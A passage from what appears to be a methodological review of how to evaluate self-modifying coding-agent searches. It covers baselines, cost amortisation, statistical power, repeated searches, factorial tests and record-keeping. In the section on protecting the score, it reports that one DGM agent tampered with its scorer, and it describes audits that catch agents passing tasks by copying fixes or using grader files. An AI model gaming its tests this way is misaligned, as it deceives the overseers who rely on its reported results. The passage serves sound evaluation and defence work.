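More attempts per task also help. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, the starting agent attempted each of the 128 tasks four times in each of two sessions. It succeeded in 103 of 512 attempts in one session and 97 in the other, a difference of only 1.2 percentage points. The choice of tasks explains part of this stability, since the agent failed 83 of them every time and solved ten every time.

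A second baseline gives the starting agent several attempts at each evaluation task and lets it submit one answer, chosen without using the hidden tests. This tests whether the evolved harness does better only because it uses more computation. That is a serious possibility because Wang and colleagues found that repeated sampling outperformed harness evolution on Terminal-Bench.

The third comparison is a search in which a fixed meta-agent makes every edit. If this search does as well as the self-modifying one, self-editing added nothing. The DGM study included such a search but did not match its cost to the full system's. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) describes a closer match, in which all methods use the same starting agent, models, task splits, rule for choosing parents and number of tokens, including tokens used for both editing and testing.

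The prompts should match too. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, one program-search system looked for the best way to pack circles into a square. With a prompt full of expert hints, it reached the best previously published result in all three runs, but with a minimal prompt it did so in only one of three.

### How many attempts the baseline should get

The number of attempts depends on how often people will use the evolved harness, because a search is a one-off expense. Zhou and colleagues spread its cost over N uses:

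cost per use = search cost / N + cost of running the agent once

Suppose a search costs $45, the starting agent costs $0.05 per task and the evolved agent costs $0.08. If a team uses the evolved agent for 100 tasks, each task costs $0.45 + $0.08 = $0.53, which would pay for ten attempts by the starting agent. Over 10,000 tasks, the cost falls to about $0.085 per task, which would pay for fewer than two attempts. The evolved agent could therefore be worth the money for a large company but not for a small project. A study should state how many tasks it assumes or report results for several values.

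A search can also pay for itself if the evolved agent solves no extra tasks but costs less to run. At $0.03 per task, the agent would save $0.02 each time and recover the $45 after 2,250 tasks.

### Counting gains and losses

A net gain of six points can hide a lot of change in both directions. Zhou and colleagues therefore report two rates:

- The acquisition rate, G, is the share of tasks that the old agent fails and the new one solves.
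- The regression rate, R, is the share that the old agent solves and the new one fails.

The net gain is G − R. (This G is a share of tasks, unlike the earlier G(A, X), which measured how much agent A improves system X.)

Suppose G is 12% and R is 6%. Each task then contributes +1 with probability 0.12, −1 with probability 0.06 and 0 otherwise. The variance of one task's contribution is

G + R − (G − R)² = 0.12 + 0.06 − 0.0036 = 0.1764

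and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.42. With n independent tasks, the standard error of the net gain is 0.42/√n. For 60 tasks that is 5.4 points, almost as large as the gain itself, and an experiment of that size would detect the improvement only about one time in five.

Researchers usually plan for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. These choices correspond to 0.84 and 1.96 standard errors, so the number of tasks needed is

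n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.1764 / 0.06² ≈ 384

The total depends on how many tasks change hands as well as on the net gain.

| Tasks gained (G) | Tasks lost (R) | Net gain | Tasks needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0% | 6 points | about 120 |
| 12% | 6% | 6 points | about 384 |
| 20% | 14% | 6 points | about 730 |
| 13.0% | 9.7% | 3.3 points | about 1,600 |

The last row uses the recovery and loss figures that TransHarness reported on DeepSWE, which has 113 tasks.

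Small gaps between agents also cannot reach significance on small task sets. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) considers an exact test that uses only the tasks on which two agents' results differ. Even if the same agent does better on all of these tasks, five are too few for significance at the 5% level (p = 0.0625), while six are enough (p = 0.031). On 60 tasks, an observed gap must therefore be at least 10 points to be significant. In simulations with 48 SWE-bench tasks and realistic patterns of differing results, 80% power required a true gap of 20.7 points.

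Some gains and losses are also due to chance. If an unchanged agent solves a task half the time, that task will count as newly solved in a quarter of all comparisons. Repeated attempts reduce this noise, but slowly. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a 2-point gain on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified takes about nine runs, and a 1-point gain about 36.

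The figure of 384 also assumes that tasks are independent, but results for tasks from the same repository tend to be correlated. *RealSWE* (2026) resamples its results by repository 10,000 times so that its confidence intervals reflect this dependence. For planning, a standard approximation divides the number of tasks by 1 + (c − 1)ρ, where c is the number of tasks per repository and ρ is the correlation between their results. With an illustrative ρ of 0.05, 384 tasks from 12 repositories are equivalent to about 150 independent tasks, while 384 tasks from 96 repositories are equivalent to about 334. Adding repositories is therefore better than adding tasks from the same few projects.

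### Repeating the whole search

Testing on 10,000 tasks would precisely measure the agent that one search produced, but it wouldn't show how often another search from the same starting point would turn out differently. The second search might find a better tool early on, or make a bad edit and never recover from it.

Let s be the standard deviation of the true gain between searches, m the number of searches, n the number of evaluation tasks and v the variance per task. The standard error of the average gain is roughly

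√(s²/m + v/n)

Adding tasks shrinks only the second term. If s is 4 points and v is 0.1764, as before, one search with 384 tasks has a standard error of 4.5 points. Increasing the number of tasks to 10,000 lowers this only to 4.0 points, but running five searches with 384 tasks lowers it to 2.8.

The right unit to count depends on the question. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) compares fixed agents and treats the task as the unit, so three attempts at one task count as one unit. Ren and colleagues compare search methods and treat the whole search as the unit.

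Their results also give an idea of how large s might be. Across three searches, the scores of both the DGM's and HGM's final agents had a standard deviation of 1.7 points on the tasks used in the search. On SWE-bench Verified, HGM's three agents scored 62%, 66% and 68%, a standard deviation of 3.1 points. These figures include evaluation noise, so the true spread may be smaller, but three searches are too few to measure it well. The spread can also be far larger. In the Meta-Agent Challenge, three SWE-bench agents built by the same model differed by up to 38 points.

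If evaluations are precise, detecting a difference of d points between a self-modifying search and a fixed meta-agent takes about 15.7 × s²/d² searches per method, where s is the standard deviation of scores across searches with the same method. A 6-point difference takes about four searches per method if s is 3 points and 44 if s is 10. Five per method is a reasonable starting point, provided that the experimenters run more if the results vary widely.

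Repeated runs are feasible in smaller experiments. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) reports ten independent runs for each condition and task, with 15 iterations per run.

### Protecting and checking the score

The scorer must be outside the program that the agent can edit, or the agent may tamper with it, as one DGM agent did. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, a separate program scores each iteration's saved version on held-out data only after the run ends, so the results cannot influence the search. Three scripts also check the starting files for leaked answers, including identifiers of held-out tasks and names of winning methods.

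This protects the tests but does not show how an agent passed them, so the experiment also needs an audit of transcripts. Luo and colleagues first scan automatically for signs of violations, such as searches of the repository's history, contact with outside websites and use of files the grader depends on. They compare the output of any history searches with the submitted patch. Model judges then review every passing run, whether or not the scan flagged it. When the first judge accepts a pass, a second checks for violations without seeing the first verdict. Disagreements changed the outcome in 7.9% of cases.

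In a self-modification experiment, the auditor should examine passing runs from both the old and new agents without knowing which agent produced each one. With 384 tasks, a G of 12% and an R of 6% mean about 46 tasks gained and 23 lost. If the new agent copied the fixes for ten of the 46, the net gain would fall from 23 tasks to 13, or from 6 percentage points to 3.4. Auditing only the new agent would be unfair, because the old agent may have passed some of the 23 lost tasks only by copying.

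### When the model changes too

Some systems change both the model and the harness, and a simple before-and-after comparison cannot show which one helped. Zhou and colleagues propose testing all four combinations. Let j₀₀ be the score of the old model in the old harness, j₁₀ the new model in the old harness, j₀₁ the old model in the new harness, and j₁₁ the new model in the new harness. The interaction is

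I = j₁₁ − j₁₀ − j₀₁ + j₀₀

A positive value means that the two changes together did more than the sum of their separate effects.

The DGM results include all four scores on the same 200 tasks, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the old model and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the new one.

| | Starting harness | Evolved harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

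The new model alone lost a point, the new harness alone gained 30, and both together gained 39.5. The interaction is 59.5 − 19.0 − 50.0 + 20.0 = 10.5 points, which suggests that the newer model made better use of the evolved harness. However, the interaction combines the noise of four scores, so its standard error would be about 6 points if they were independent. The standard error is probably smaller because all four scores use the same tasks, but 10.5 points is still only moderate evidence.

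The interaction can be positive even when the new system is worse than the old one. If the old pair scored 50%, the two mixed pairs 40% and 42%, and the new pair 45%, the interaction would be +13 points, but the new system would score five points lower than the old one. The new model and harness would work better together than in either mixed pair, but replacing either part of the old system alone would lower its score.

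*HarnessForge* (2026) trains the model and evolves the harness together. It includes baselines that change only one of the two, but other methods produced those baselines. A more direct test would run HarnessForge's trained model in the original harness, and the original model in HarnessForge's evolved harness.

### What to preserve

Zhou and colleagues argue that other researchers should be able to reproduce the whole course of a search, not just its final agent. To make that possible, a report should preserve:

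- The starting agent, including its full code, the model version and all settings. Zhou and colleagues cite a study in which quality fluctuated across 35 releases of one coding harness, although the model stayed the same.
- The order of the tasks, because an early failure can prompt an edit that affects everything afterwards.
- Every candidate, including the rejected ones, with its scores. The number of candidates determines how much luck the winner could have had, and researchers can test old versions on new tasks later.
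- The exact version of the evaluator, including its tests, containers and grading code.
- All costs, with the search, the final evaluation and ordinary use listed separately, along with running time and human work.
- The transcript, patch and grader output of every attempt. An audit like the one by Shao and colleagues needs these as well as the task's rules, to establish whether an agent used a shortcut and received credit for it.

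A report should also state what happens to attempts that fail for technical reasons. Wang and colleagues count sandbox crashes and timeouts as failures. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, replaces failed or contaminated attempts with new ones and keeps the originals for auditing. Counting crashes as failures seems better when the cause is unclear, since some harnesses overload their own environments. Either rule can be fair if the experimenters choose it in advance and apply it to every agent.

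### What studies omit, and what the full design costs

The controls most often missing are repeated-sampling baselines, separate evaluation tasks and repeated searches. Wang and colleagues note that earlier work on harness evolution, including Meta-Harness and AHE, lacks the first two. Li and colleagues reviewed 13 other benchmarks for evolving agents and found that only four explicitly excluded held-out tasks from the updates. More than four may have done so, because Li and colleagues counted a control as missing if the paper did not mention it, and they were presenting a competing benchmark.

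The DGM study included a fixed meta-agent but did not repeat its SWE-bench searches. Ren and colleagues repeated theirs with one of their two models but included neither a repeated-sampling baseline nor a fixed meta-agent.

The full design is no longer very expensive. Ren and colleagues estimate that one DGM search with DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 43 hours and cost $45 for 810 task attempts, or about $0.056 per attempt including edits. The original DGM run cost about $22,000, and its attempts cost about $5.83 each. The table applies both sets of prices to an experiment with five self-modifying searches, five fixed meta-agent searches and 400 evaluation tasks.

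| Part of the experiment | Amount | At the DeepSeek price | At the original DGM price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches | 10 | $450 | $220,000 |
| Re-testing the three best candidates from each search on 100 selection tasks | 3,000 attempts | $167 | $17,500 |
| Scoring the ten final agents | 4,000 attempts | $222 | $23,300 |
| Scoring the frozen starting agent five times | 2,000 attempts | $111 | $11,700 |
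| Total | | about $950 | about $272,500 |

The five scores of the frozen agent can also serve as the repeated-sampling baseline, though choosing among the answers would add a small cost. The totals exclude that cost, the transcript audit and any human work. Harder evaluation tasks would cost more per attempt. The ten searches would take about 18 days if run one after another, but they could run in parallel.

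Many academic groups could afford this design with a cheap model, though few could have at the original price. Finding 400 recent, well-tested tasks from enough different repositories is probably the harder part now.
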